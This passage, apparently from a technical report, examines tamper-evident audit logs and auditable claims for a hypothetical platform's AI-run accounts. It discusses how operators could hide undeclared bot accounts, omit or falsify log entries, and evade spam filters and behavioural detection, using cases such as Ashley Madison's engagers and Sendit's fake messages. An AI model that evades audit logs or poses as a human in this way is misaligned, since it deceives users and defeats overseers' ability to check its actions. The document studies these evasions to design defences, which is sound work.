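|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and consistency proofs | Work | Still work |
| Harbour proves to an auditor what the entry was | Yes | No |
| An outsider tests a guess about the like | No | No |
| Someone who kept a copy of the salt and the like proves what the entry was | Yes | Yes |

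Deletion also gives a dishonest company a way to destroy evidence. Harbour could delete the salt for a like that an employee had ordered from "Nina Walks", then claim that the new user had requested the deletion.

To prevent this, Harbour can commit to different parts of an entry separately. The IETF's *SD-JWT* (2025) does this for credentials. The issuer replaces each field that the holder may want to hide with a salted hash, and the holder later reveals only the fields she chooses. At Harbour, one salt could cover the target and the text, and another could cover the service, the model, the trigger and the approver. If a user demanded erasure, Harbour would delete only the first salt and could still prove that the welcome service had liked something on a staff member's command. Harbour should log each erasure as a separate entry, so that a burst of erasures after a journalist's phone call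 would stand out.

### Erasing a message by destroying its key

Harbour may need the full text of a private message if a user says the assistant threatened her. It can encrypt each message with a different random key, keep the keys in a separate table, and erase a message by destroying its key. Copies that Harbour can't easily delete, such as those on last year's backup tapes, also become unreadable, as long as the key isn't on a tape too.

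Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway has a related procedure for old records:

1. It finds the rows that are older than the retention period.
2. It clears the columns that contain the encrypted content.
3. It marks each row as redacted but deletes none of them.
4. It adds an entry for the redaction to the hash chain.

The chain still passes its check because each row's hash covers a digest of the content and the gateway's decision, but not the encrypted text.

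Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the gateway encrypts everything with a single master key, so destroying the key to erase one message would erase them all. The gateway deletes the encrypted text instead, and someone with an old backup and the master key could still read the message. The digests also remain. The gateway uses a plain SHA-256 hash of the message when it checks a user's signature. If the audit rows contain that hash, an outsider who obtained them could still guess a short message such as "yes, cancel it". Kodathala's claim that the content becomes unrecoverable is too strong, but salting the hashes and using a separate key for each message would fix both problems.

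### Opening three messages out of a hundred

Suppose a court wants to see three of the hundred messages that Harbour Assistant sent in one batch. The other 97 went to people who have nothing to do with the case. The Flight Recorder can open single entries because it gives every event a different key, which it computes in two stages:

Kₜ = HKDF(master, epoch_idₜ)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event_idᵢ)

HKDF is a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. The same inputs always give the same key, but nobody can recover the secret from the key. HKDF derives a key Kₜ from the master secret for each epoch, or batch of events, and then derives a key kₜ,ᵢ from Kₜ for each event in that epoch.

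Harbour would send the court's expert three event keys, with the encrypted payloads, the records and their inclusion proofs. For each message, she would then do the following:

1. She decrypts the payload with its event key.
2. She hashes the text and compares the result with the hash in the record.
3. She uses the inclusion proof to check that the record is in the published log.

Her three keys don't open any of the other messages. But if she obtained the epoch key, she could compute all hundred event keys and read the whole epoch. By the same formulas, anyone with the master secret could read every epoch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a subpoena could force the operator to hand over the epoch key, so they say the scheme protects the other messages in a cooperative audit but not when someone compels full disclosure. For future work, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which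 could show that an event followed a policy without revealing its content.

The key hierarchy also makes erasure harder. Destroying an event key achieves nothing while the epoch key exists, because Harbour can recompute the event key from it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy the epoch-key material or re-encrypt it under another key. But destroying the epoch key is not enough while the master secret survives, because Harbour can use that secret to recompute it.

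Harbour would do better to give each message an independent random key. At 32 bytes per key and 30,000 replies a day, the table of keys would grow by about 1 MB a day. Harbour could hand over three keys or destroy one without affecting the other messages. A court could still demand the whole table, but the table would not include any keys Harbour had already destroyed.

### What the records still show

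A reader who can't decrypt the messages may still learn a lot from the records. The Flight Recorder leaves the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity unencrypted. Suppose Harbour runs a support service for users in distress, and each record identifies the recipient by a fixed code. The reader can see that the service sent one person 40 messages between 2 and 4 a.m. on three nights, then none. If the recipient's sister was with her when a reply arrived at 2:14 a.m., the sister can use that time to find the recipient's code and count all the other messages sent to her.

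Harbour can remove most of these clues. It should make a new commitment to the recipient in every record, so that two messages to the same person look unrelated. It can put the exact time inside a commitment, leaving only the hour in plain text, and replace the service's name with a neutral code. It should also pad messages to standard lengths before encrypting them. Outsiders could then no longer spot a suspicious burst of messages to one person from the records alone, and an auditor would have to ask Harbour to open some entries.

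The recipient may want a complete list of what Harbour's systems have sent her. A verifiable map indexed by recipient could provide it, but Harbour should restrict who can search it. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2025) describes logs for messaging services that show entries only to participants who need them. Harbour could likewise allow searches only from the recipient's own account.

### What European regulators have said

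The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, has published final guidance on personal data in permanent ledgers. It adopted the *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July 2026 after a public consultation. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* found very few changes from the draft.

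The EDPB's guidelines concern blockchains, and part of them does not apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself. Harbour's log is closer to that kind of blockchain than to Bitcoin. But the EDPB says its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain containing personal data, and a regulator who received a complaint about Harbour's log would probably start with them.

The EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data, even if the hash uses a salt or a secret key. It says plain hashes are generally not enough to protect confidentiality on a public blockchain. Once an organisation deletes the salt or key, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided the salt was well chosen and never leaked, and the hash function remains unbroken.

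But elsewhere in the guidelines, the EDPB advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain, because erasing or correcting it is often difficult. This seems to conflict with its advice to use keyed hashes as proof that data exists. The EDPB probably means that organisations should keep personal data off the chain if they can, and use a keyed hash or a commitment if they can't.

The EDPB is most positive about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which it says are useless to anyone once the original data and the secret value are gone. A salted SHA-256 hash is not quite perfectly hiding, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every salt. A Pedersen commitment is perfectly hiding. It is computed as gᵐhʳ, where g and h are fixed public values, m is the message written as a number, and r is random. For every possible message, some value of r gives the same result, so no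 amount of computing could show which message Harbour had used. But with a large quantum computer, Harbour could find a second message and a matching value of r, then claim it had logged that message instead. The log is meant to prevent this, so the salted hash looks like the better choice.

No technique guarantees compliance. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. It also rejected the view that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the law.

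Whether a record is personal data may also depend on who holds it. Draft EDPB guidelines on anonymisation, open for comment until 30 October 2026, follow a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on this question. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for the organisation that has the key to it and anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. A university that studied Harbour's log for its own purposes and had none of the salts might therefore hold anonymous data. An audit firm working on Harbour's instructions would not, because under the draft its position is the same as its client's.

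Exact times could still be a problem for the university. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) explains that one of the draft's three tests is whether the data contains a unique combination of values relating to one person. A service name combined with a time to the millisecond could easily be unique.

### A record of what everyone did

A log of every user's actions would be a surveillance record, however well Harbour protected it. Harbour's databases already contain most of the same facts. But people can dismiss a leaked list of likes as a fake, whereas anyone can check a log entry using its salt and a witnessed root, for as long as a copy exists. A government that wanted to know who had liked an opposition leader's posts could demand the salts, and those users would find it very hard to deny having liked them.

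The best reply is to collect less. If the log covers only platform-run accounts, users appear in it only when Harbour's systems act on their posts, answer them or write to them, and the objection is much weaker. Brömme also warns against recording everything. He proposes anchoring high-impact events, such as human approvals and data transfers, immediately or individually, while routine messages stay in local storage and go into periodic batches. His approach would work well for an honest company, but a dishonest one could classify its most embarrassing actions as routine, so an outside body should approve the categories.

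Harbour can also limit how long it keeps the records. The EDPB says organisations should not assume the lifetime of a blockchain is an appropriate retention period. Harbour could delete the salts for likes after 90 days, start a new log every year, and eventually destroy all but the final checkpoints of the old ones. But a user who complained on day 91 could not prove which system had liked her post unless she had kept the salt herself. Harbour should keep the salts for any entries already in dispute.

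Finally, auditors can check a random sample instead of reading every entry. If 1% of the entries name the wrong service and an auditor opens 500 at random, the chance that she finds no error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. She should choose the entries after a witnessed checkpoint covers them, and Harbour should log each one it opens for her. A sample this small would almost certainly miss a single false entry among a billion. Harbour could make some of those entries detectable by sending the salt with each private message, so that the recipient's app could check the entry without an auditor seeing it.

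## Automated accounts that the platform does not declare

Everything so far has concerned accounts that Harbour admits to running. Suppose its managers also create an account called Marta Lind, give it a photograph and a home town, and have a language model write its posts. They tell nobody outside the company and leave the account out of the log.

A suspicious user searches the log for posts by Marta, an undeclared automated account, and finds nothing. The result would be the same if Marta were a real person, because the log covers only the accounts that Harbour declares. The hashes match, and the witnesses have signed every checkpoint. With a verifiable map of accounts, Harbour could even prove that the log has no entries for Marta and offer this as evidence that Marta is human.

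### Ashley Madison's "engagers"

Ashley Madison, a dating site for people looking for affairs, ran accounts like Marta's for years. Men could join for free but had to pay to send messages. Employees and contractors created fake profiles of women, known inside the company as "angels" or "hosts", and programs called "engagers" used them to contact men. Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* later reported opening lines that the journalist Annalee Newitz found in the site's source code, such as "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol".

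A man who wanted to answer had to buy credits. Morris (2016) reports in *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters* that Newitz found internal documents showing that 80% of first purchases came from men trying to contact a bot. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that the company built the fake profiles from the photographs and details of real members who had been inactive for at least a year. Customers could not tell these profiles from real ones, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016).

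In August 2015 hackers published data from Ashley Madison, and Newitz searched the member database for signs of activity. Three columns had names such as "bc_email_last_time" and "bc_chat_last_time". After consulting two analysts, Newitz took the dates in them to show when members had last checked their messages or used the chat. More than 20 million men seemed to have checked their messages, but only about 1,500 women. According to *Ashley Madison and women* (Reisinger, 2015), Newitz estimated that about 12,000 of the 5.5 million female profiles belonged to active women.

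On 31 August the site's owner, Avid Life Media, replied that the reporter had misunderstood the fields. This was true, but it did not say what the fields meant, and a full explanation would have revealed the bots. The company also invited people to visit the site and decide for themselves.

Newitz published a correction the same day. Two readers had pointed to the source code that filled in those columns, and the dates were actually when a bot had last contacted each member. Hardly any women had dates because the bots rarely wrote to them. The leak contained only four of about 550 tables, and none of them recorded what human members did.

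Another column, "ishost", marked the 70,572 accounts that the bots used, all but 43 of them female. Bots had sent mail to about 20 million of the 31 million men and started chats with about 11 million. The FTC counted only 28,417 engager profiles in 2014, perhaps because the leaked database still included retired accounts.

Avid Life Media therefore knew which accounts were fake and which members they had contacted. Its customers found out only after hackers broke into the company's systems and its source code was leaked, and then only with the help of two outsiders.

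### The audit and the settlement

The company admitted to the bots in July 2016, under new executives. A report it had commissioned from the accounting firm Ernst & Young confirmed that programs had impersonated women. Sharp and Martell (2016) describe the report's findings in *Infidelity website Ashley Madison facing FTC probe, CEO apologizes*. The company shut down the fake profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014 and in the rest of the world by late 2015, but some American users exchanged messages with foreign bots until late 2015.

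Digital Trends noted that the company offered no evidence that it had stopped. It's hard to see what evidence the company could have offered, since an ordinary database export with no bot messages would look the same whether the bots had stopped or someone had deleted the rows.

In December 2016 the company, by then renamed ruby Corp., settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia. The settlement was for $17.5 million, but the company paid only $1,657,000 because it could not afford the rest, according to the New York Attorney General's announcement, reproduced in *$17.5 Million Settlement With Owner Of Ashleymadison.com* (Dissent, 2016). The FTC (2016) reported its own share as $828,500.

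The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) forbids the company from misleading American users about how much it uses engager profiles, whether it created a profile, or how many real users and real women it has. The independent assessments required every two years for 20 years cover only data security. The FTC can check for bots by demanding sworn reports and documents, interviewing employees, and having its investigators pose as customers.

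A sworn report deters lying more than a press statement does, because lying under oath is a crime. But the report still comes from the company, and the order doesn't require any record that would let an assessor count the bots.

### Giving every post an entry

A full-coverage log has an entry for every post, human or automated, that states the post's origin. If Harbour leaves Marta out of this log, outsiders can find the gap.

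| Post | Log of declared bots | Full-coverage log |
|---|---|---|
| By a real user | No entry | Entry with a user as its origin |
| By Harbour Assistant | Entry naming the service | Entry naming the service |
| By Marta, if Harbour leaves her out | No entry, as for a real user | No entry, unlike every honest post |
| By Marta, if Harbour lies about her | The lie is unnecessary | Entry with a user as its origin, which is false |

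If Harbour leaves Marta out of the log, anyone who sees one of her posts can ask for its entry and find that there isn't one. If Harbour falsely records that the post came from a human, it has signed a specific lie, and the witnesses' signatures show when. If Ashley Madison had kept such a log, it would have had to record women as the senders of messages from 70,572 accounts that its own database marked as hosts. An investigator with both records could have compared them account by account, and the company would have struggled to explain the discrepancies as an oversight.

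Harbour can't reliably detect when a user pastes in text from a chatbot or connects a program that posts for her while she sleeps, so it can't be sure that an account is "human". It does know what its own systems and employees do. The entry should therefore state that no Harbour employee or software acted through the account.

A log of public posts would need little storage. If Harbour's users published 100 million posts a day, the log would grow by about 51 GB daily at the Agent Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per entry. It would also reveal little that people couldn't copy from the site, as long as it used salted hashes so that users could still delete their posts.

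But it would have missed most of what Ashley Madison's bots did, because they worked through private messages. Covering messages and likes as well would bring back the surveillance problem. Salted commitments would reduce that problem and still let recipients check that a message had an entry and a stated origin. Even so, a platform for dissidents might reasonably decide that the risk was too great.

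### Receipts on the posts that people see

Few users will ever ask for an entry, so their apps should do it for them. Harbour can attach a receipt to each post, made up of the log entry, its inclusion proof and a checkpoint. Before showing the post, the app does the following:

1. It hashes the post and compares the result with the content hash in the entry.
2. It checks the inclusion proof against the checkpoint and makes sure that enough witnesses have signed.
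3. If either step fails, it hides the post and keeps a copy as evidence.

For a log of a billion entries, the hashes in the proof take up 960 bytes, so someone who read 300 posts a day would download less than 300 KB of hashes a day.

New posts would have to wait for the next checkpoint, which could take a minute. Certificate Transparency avoids this kind of delay by letting a log's operator sign a promise to add a certificate within a fixed time. Harbour could sign a similar promise for each post. The app would show the post immediately and request the full proof a few minutes later. If Harbour failed to provide the proof, the user would have a signed promise that Harbour had broken.

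Because Harbour writes the app, it could add an exception for Marta in the next update, or quietly turn the check off for everyone. The receipts therefore need to be read by at least one program that Harbour doesn't control, such as a browser extension from a consumer group or an independent app. A few thousand people using such a program would be enough to make exceptions risky, as long as Harbour couldn't tell who they were.

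A like count must be checked differently because it is only a number on the screen. If a post shows 500 likes, the app can pick a random number between 1 and 500, say 317, and ask for the receipt of the 317th like. If the company had made up 50 of the 500 likes, it would fail this test one time in ten.

### How many checks are enough

The same reasoning shows how much a random sample of posts can establish. If a fraction p of posts have no entry, the chance that at least one of n random checks finds a missing entry is

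1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one post in a thousand has no entry (p = 0.001), an auditor who checks 2,995 random posts has a 95% chance of finding at least one without an entry. If she finds none, she can exclude a rate of 0.1% or more at 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean result would occur at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%.

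| Rate of missing entries to exclude | Clean checks needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 |

The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the platform, so the method takes little work even on a large one. But on a platform with 100 million posts a day, a rate just under 0.1% would still allow almost 100,000 unlogged posts daily. That would be enough to sway one town's election or make one advertiser look good.

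The sample must also be random and drawn from the posts people actually see. If Harbour supplies the list of posts, it will leave out Marta's. If the auditor uses her own account, Harbour may recognise it and show her only logged posts.

Even an honestly drawn sample can miss bots that contact only some members. Ashley Madison's bots wrote almost exclusively to men, and the FTC alleged that the bots contacted members who had no credits. A female auditor, or a man who had already paid, would probably have found nothing. A better audit would have 3,000 volunteers of different ages, sexes and towns each check one random post, and would separately sample any groups that the company has a reason to deceive.

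Sampling detects missing entries but not false ones. If Harbour logs all of Marta's posts as posts by a user, the auditor could check every post on the platform and find nothing wrong.

### Inventing the user as well

User signatures don't solve this problem, because Harbour can create Marta's key along with her account. Her posts then have receipts, valid signatures and entries in the right order. A second writer that Harbour's agents can't interfere with would record the same posts, and its records wouldn't show that Marta doesn't exist either, unless they also included which program had used her key.

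Evidence that there is a person behind the key has to come from somebody outside Harbour.

### Proof of personhood

A proof-of-personhood scheme tries to give each living person one credential. The best-known private scheme, World, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they haven't enrolled before. In 2025 Match Group, which owns the dating app Tinder, announced a trial of World's credentials in Japan.

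On Harbour, such a scheme could work like this:

1. A new user enrols with an outside issuer, which checks that she is a person and has no other credential.
2. Her phone uses the credential to compute a number just for Harbour. She gets the same number every time she joins Harbour and an unrelated one on any other site.
3. The phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that the number comes from a valid credential, without revealing whose it is.
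4. Harbour puts the number and the proof in the log when it opens her account.

An auditor can then check that every supposed user has a valid proof and that no number appears twice. Harbour can't make up a number for Marta because it can't produce the matching proof, unless it owns the issuer or has an arrangement with it.

It could borrow a credential instead. An employee might lend his to Marta, or Harbour might pay strangers for theirs. If a credential cost $20 (an invented price), equipping Ashley Madison's 70,572 host accounts would have cost about $1.4 million. The site earned an estimated $47.4 million in the United States in 2015, according to the FTC, so the company could have afforded it. But it would have had to deal with tens of thousands of people, any of whom could have revealed the arrangement.

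Harbour could get accounts more cheaply by taking over those of former users, who proved long ago that they were people. Ashley Madison did something similar when it took photographs from members who had stopped using the site. To prevent such takeovers, the log should require a fresh proof from the owner's phone every few months and mark accounts without one as unverified.

Even a fresh proof shows only that a person took part at that moment. That person may have handed the account to a language model a minute later. Some people also won't let a company scan their eyes, or live where no issuer operates. If Harbour lets them stay without a credential, as it probably should, Marta can stay without one too. Personhood proofs are therefore most useful for a narrower claim, such as that at least 10,000 different people signed a petition.

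### Phones and behaviour

The devices used to create accounts also leave evidence. Gizmodo reports that tens of thousands of Ashley Madison's host accounts had internet addresses suggesting that people in the company's office had created them. Many also used ashleymadison.com email addresses. This evidence is strong, but the company held it, and a more careful company would have used a different network.

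Apple and Google can sign a statement that a request came from a genuine copy of an app on a real phone. If the log included these statements, Harbour would have to run Marta from a phone instead of a server. But phones are cheap, and one phone can serve many accounts. To protect privacy, the statements generally don't identify the phone, so an outsider may not notice that a thousand accounts share it. People who use the website on a computer might have no such statement.

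Outsiders can also look for accounts that behave like machines, such as those that post at regular intervals or repeat the same phrases. Ashley Madison's staff worked to avoid such detection. According to a comment in the code, start times were random so that the engagers wouldn't all appear at once. In emails quoted in Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, an employee asked whether fake profiles in different states could share photographs, and a colleague said no, because members travelled and might notice.

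The site's spam filter would have caught the bots, so developers wrote exceptions for them. This suggests that behavioural detection worked on the bots of that time, at least for someone who could see all the messages, though individual customers saw only their own.

Detection has since become harder because language models don't need a fixed list of opening lines. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview for several months from late 2024, arguing with people who didn't know the accounts were AI. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, and most members learned of the experiment only when the moderators announced it in April 2025.

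A bot's behaviour also doesn't reveal who runs it. If an outside researcher showed that Marta was software, Harbour could blame a spammer and delete the account.

### Messages that nobody else could have sent

A better test creates a situation in which only the platform could have acted. Users of the apps Sendit and NGL post a link on social media so that their friends can send them anonymous questions. Gizmodo reports that in 2022 the technology site TechCrunch posted links from both apps, deleted them immediately, before anyone had seen them, and still received questions.

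The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) later described similar evidence about Sendit. According to the complaint, a user shared a prompt in such a way that no real person saw it, and still received messages including "your smile is cute:))". The complaint alleges that Sendit's owner, Iconic Hearts, sent about 279 million fake messages between 2021 and 2024, drawn from a list of just over 175. The company called them "engagement posts".

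Sendit also sold a subscription that promised to identify the senders. The test user bought it, and for each of three fake messages Sendit gave the hint that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone. If the allegation is true, Sendit charged the customer for false information indicating that a person had sent the messages. The FTC's case page lists the suit as pending.

Someone could try the same test on Harbour by opening a new account, writing a post visible only to that account, and waiting. If Marta likes the post, the like must have come from Harbour's own systems or someone with access to them, not from outside spammers. Investigators should repeat the test with many accounts and record it. But a company that knows about the test can program its bots to ignore posts with no audience, and the test can't expose a hidden account that only publishes its own posts.

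App stores could make such tests more effective. In February 2022 Apple threatened to remove Sendit because of complaints and refund requests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company's founder replied that it would make sure real humans sent all the messages. The department alleges that the company did not do so. Apple had no easy way to verify the promise. A store that required receipts and ran a few hundred test accounts of its own could enforce the log much as browsers enforce Certificate Transparency.

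### People who know

Employees and leaks have exposed undeclared automated accounts that outside tests could not. Ashley Madison's leaked emails showed managers ordering 500 "angels" for India and planning more for Japan and Portugal. According to the FTC, NGL began sending computer-generated messages in 2022 after failing to attract much interest. In its case against NGL, the FTC used a comment by Figueiredo, one of the defendants, that users shared their links every day and "all they get is fake questions" (*Anonymous messaging app targeting teens*, 2024).

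Such evidence often comes late and can cause great harm. The Ashley Madison emails about fake profiles date from 2012 and 2013, two or three years before the leak, which also exposed the personal details of more than 36 million people. Insiders can also exaggerate. A former spokesperson for the site threatened to reveal that there were "really no women" on it, a claim that went further than the evidence supports.

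Whistleblowers may also become rarer. Ashley Madison needed bot profiles in 31 languages and struggled to find people who could write convincing ones. Its chief executive complained in 2013 that staff were slow and expensive and had creative blocks. A language model can now write those profiles in an afternoon, so a hidden programme that once needed dozens of people might need two or three engineers.

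A full-coverage log would make each leak more useful as evidence. Suppose one of those engineers gives a journalist a list of 5,000 hidden accounts. Without the log, Harbour can call the list a forgery, or say these were test accounts it had always labelled. With the log, the journalist can look up each account's entries, find Harbour's signed statement that nobody at the company was running the account, and see from the witnesses' signatures that Harbour made the statement long before the leak. She would still need to show that the list was genuine, for example by using it to predict which accounts would post the same slogan the next morning.

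## Turning the log into claims that outsiders can check

Suppose Harbour states on its website, "Our automated accounts never like political posts without an AI label." A journalist downloads the log, checks the witnesses' signatures and looks for a like that would prove the company wrong. She finds that one of the accounts, "Nina Walks", liked a post about bus fares. The words "Run by Harbour" appeared on Nina's profile but not beside the like. Harbour can reply that bus fares aren't political, or that a label on the profile is enough, and the log can't settle either point.

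Zhao proposes settling such questions before anyone opens the records. A claim about an AI agent is auditable when it fixes four things:

- the policy that the actions must follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and that the checker can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

A checker can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records include every action in scope and that each one followed the policy. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one genuine action in scope broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the checker has to name the missing record.

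Zhao adapted this from accounting. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking companies' statements, accountants ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence. But Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter), which accountants rely on. Under this stricter approach, one unlabelled like among two million would contradict Harbour's claim, because Harbour wrote "never".

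### One month of political likes

The sentence on Harbour's website doesn't say whether the label belongs beside the like, on the account's profile or even on the political post. It also gives no dates. An auditable version for October 2026 might look like this:

| Element | Harbour's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy | Political likes, version 2: when a listed account likes a political post, Harbour's servers must send the words "AI account" beside its name, both in the notification and in the post's list of likes |
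| Actions and period | Every like, including any later withdrawn, by the 412 accounts on a list that Harbour published in September, from 1 to 31 October, UTC |
| Records and writers | The gateway log, written by Harbour; a copy of the database's journal of changes, which an audit firm receives on its own machine as the database writes it. Both include the label stored with each like |
| Decision rule | One unlabelled like on a political post contradicts the claim. Support requires every like to match in both records and every political one to have the label |

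This version of the claim covers only the accounts on the list, so an unlabelled like by the undeclared "Marta Lind" would not make it false. If Harbour widened the claim to every account that its staff or software controls, nobody could show that the records covered them all, because a platform can invent users. Outsiders have a chance of checking the narrower claim.

### Which posts are political

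The claim still needs a definition of "political", which cryptography can't provide. Zhao lists rules that depend on meaning among the things that can't be decided from an agent's records.

Harbour could count any post that names a candidate, a party or a question on the ballot. Anyone can apply a fixed rule like this and get the same answer. But it would miss a cartoon of the prime minister and include birthday wishes to someone who shares a candidate's name.

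People would judge the posts better. Three readers from outside the company could use a published guide to judge each post as it stood when the account liked it, without seeing whether the like had a label. But if the 412 accounts gave two million likes in October and a reader spent ten seconds on each, each reader would need about 5,600 hours, or three years of full-time work. The readers could check a random sample instead, but a clean sample supports only a claim such as "fewer than one in a thousand".

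A program called a classifier could sort all two million posts into political and other. Harbour and its critics would have to agree on the classifier's version and threshold before October, and the log should contain its hash. Otherwise, Harbour could wait until November and pick a classifier that labels the inconvenient posts as not political.

They would also need to test the classifier, and one overall score isn't enough. In an example from Zhao, rules for detecting AI agents with more permissions than they need were tested on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The rules scored 0.654 overall on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. But the score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source, and flagging every configuration scored 0.601. Harbour's classifier might similarly recognise party adverts almost perfectly but fail on jokes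 or on posts in Welsh.

It is probably best to have the classifier check every post and have people read the ones near its threshold and a random sample of the rest. The claim should define "political" as whatever this procedure labels political. Some people will still object that bus fares are political, but they will be disagreeing with a published definition.

### With only the policy document

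If the journalist has only Harbour's policy and the settings of its welcome service, she can't determine whether the claim is true. The settings show that the service was supposed to attach a label whenever the classifier flagged a post, but they contain no likes from October. They could still save her time, because a service with no step for adding labels would be the obvious place to look for violations.

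### With only Harbour's log

Suppose that she also has the gateway log. It contains two million likes by the listed accounts, 40,000 of them on political posts, and all 40,000 have the label. Every signature is valid, and the witnesses have signed every checkpoint. She still cannot tell whether the claim is true, and Zhao has a short proof of this.

The proof assumes that the party under audit writes its own records and may leave actions out, but never records an action it didn't take. It also assumes that any independent writer is outside that party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

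Applied to Harbour, the argument goes like this:

1. In one possible October, the listed accounts gave exactly the two million likes in the log. The claim is true.
2. In another possible October, they gave the same two million likes and one more. An old script made "Nina Walks" like a candidate's post without a label and wrote no log entry. The claim is false.
3. The log is identical in both cases, down to the last hash and signature.
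4. A rule that reads only the log must therefore return the same verdict in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
6. A sound rule can therefore return only "undecidable".

The same holds whenever a violation could have happened without changing the independent records. Better cryptography on Harbour's own log can't help, just as the hash chain didn't help Dai and colleagues detect false records.

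The proof is simple and depends mostly on Zhao's definition of "sound", under which a rule can't support a claim if a violation is possible, however unlikely. Courts and accountants would usually accept less than certainty. If Harbour had run test likes through every tool all month and found no gap, it would be reasonable to believe the claim, even though no sound rule could support it. Harbour could also make a claim that sampling can test, such as "at least 99.9% of our political likes have a label".

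### With an independent record

The verdict changes to "supported" if the audit firm's copy of the journal contains the same two million likes with the same labels, and if no like by a listed account can reach users without passing through the journal. The firm would have to test the second condition itself. It should also have volunteers check that the labels their phones receive match those in the database.

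Suppose instead that the firm's copy contains a like that is missing from the gateway log. This doesn't by itself contradict the claim, because the like may have been on a post the claim doesn't cover, such as a photograph of a dog. The readers have to look at the post to find out. If its author has since deleted it and Harbour has erased the text, they can't tell whether the like contradicts the claim, which makes the whole claim undecidable.

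Zhao's invented email case has a similar gap. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. A person may have used the same account to send the fourth, so nobody can tell whether it breaks the agent's rules. Having the gateway record which program sent each email would fix this.

The verdict also depends on who counts as independent. In Zhao's model, another team at the same company qualifies if the team under audit can't control it. That is enough when the concern is a faulty agent or one careless department. But if the public suspects Harbour's management, every team at Harbour belongs to the audited party, and only an outside firm counts as independent. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail overlooks this when it recommends that a gateway or other separate component write the records because it "has no incentive to omit or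 alter" them. If Harbour owns the gateway, its managers could have it programmed to do either.

### With one proven exception

Suppose that on 14 October "Nina Walks" liked a post that urged people to vote for a named candidate. Both records include the like, and both have "none" in the label field. This like contradicts the claim, and would do so even if Harbour lost the rest of October's records or the other 39,999 political likes all had labels.

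One genuine violation is enough to contradict a claim, while supporting it requires evidence about every like, including any that nobody logged. A violation is harder to prove when it consists of something missing. In Zhao's email case, the missing item is a permission, so the verdict depends on a complete log of permissions. Harbour's entries avoid this problem because they contain "none" when an account sends no label.

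Contradicting a claim with a log entry also relies on the audited company never inventing an action. Companies rarely fabricate evidence against themselves, but an engineer with a grudge might add a fake unlabelled like to the log. The audit firm's copy guards against this because it would not include a like that never happened.

A dishonest company could exploit the rules by keeping awkward claims undecidable. If Harbour knew about the like on 14 October, it would do better to lose both records of it than to hand them over. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict. A regulator should probably go further and penalise the loss of a required record, or companies that keep poor records will do better than those that keep good ones.

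### Who gets to see the evidence

The checker so far has been a journalist with a public log, but Harbour could give different outsiders different kinds of access.

| Access | What the outsiders see | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public log | Actions, labels and times for the declared accounts, and salted hashes of private details | Enough of the witnesses, and whoever keeps the independent record |
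| Auditor under confidentiality | Everything, including private messages and the names of staff | The auditor, whom Harbour usually pays |
| Vetted researchers | The data that one study needs | The researchers, and Harbour's choice of data unless they can check it against the log |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The result and a few totals | The proof's mathematics and software, and everyone that the public log depends on |

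A public log requires the least trust in any one person because anyone can repeat the checks. But it can't contain the private messages that Harbour's systems send, and ordinary readers can't inspect the old script that bypassed the gateway. An auditor can examine both the messages and the script. The public then sees only the auditor's conclusion, and an auditor who wants Harbour's business next year has a reason to be lenient.

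Researchers usually publish their methods, and a second team can ask for the same data, but the data itself may be incomplete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers studying misinformation left out about half of its US users, though it had told them the data included everyone. With a witnessed log and a verifiable map, researchers could have checked whether they had received every entry the company had logged.

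A zero-knowledge proof would let Harbour show that its log agrees with the claim without revealing the posts or the users. Harbour would publish the checkpoints from the beginning and end of October, the policy and the classifier's hash. It would then prove a statement along these lines: "We know every entry between these two checkpoints. For each like by a listed account, we know a text that matches the content hash, and either the classifier does not flag that text or the label reads 'AI account'."

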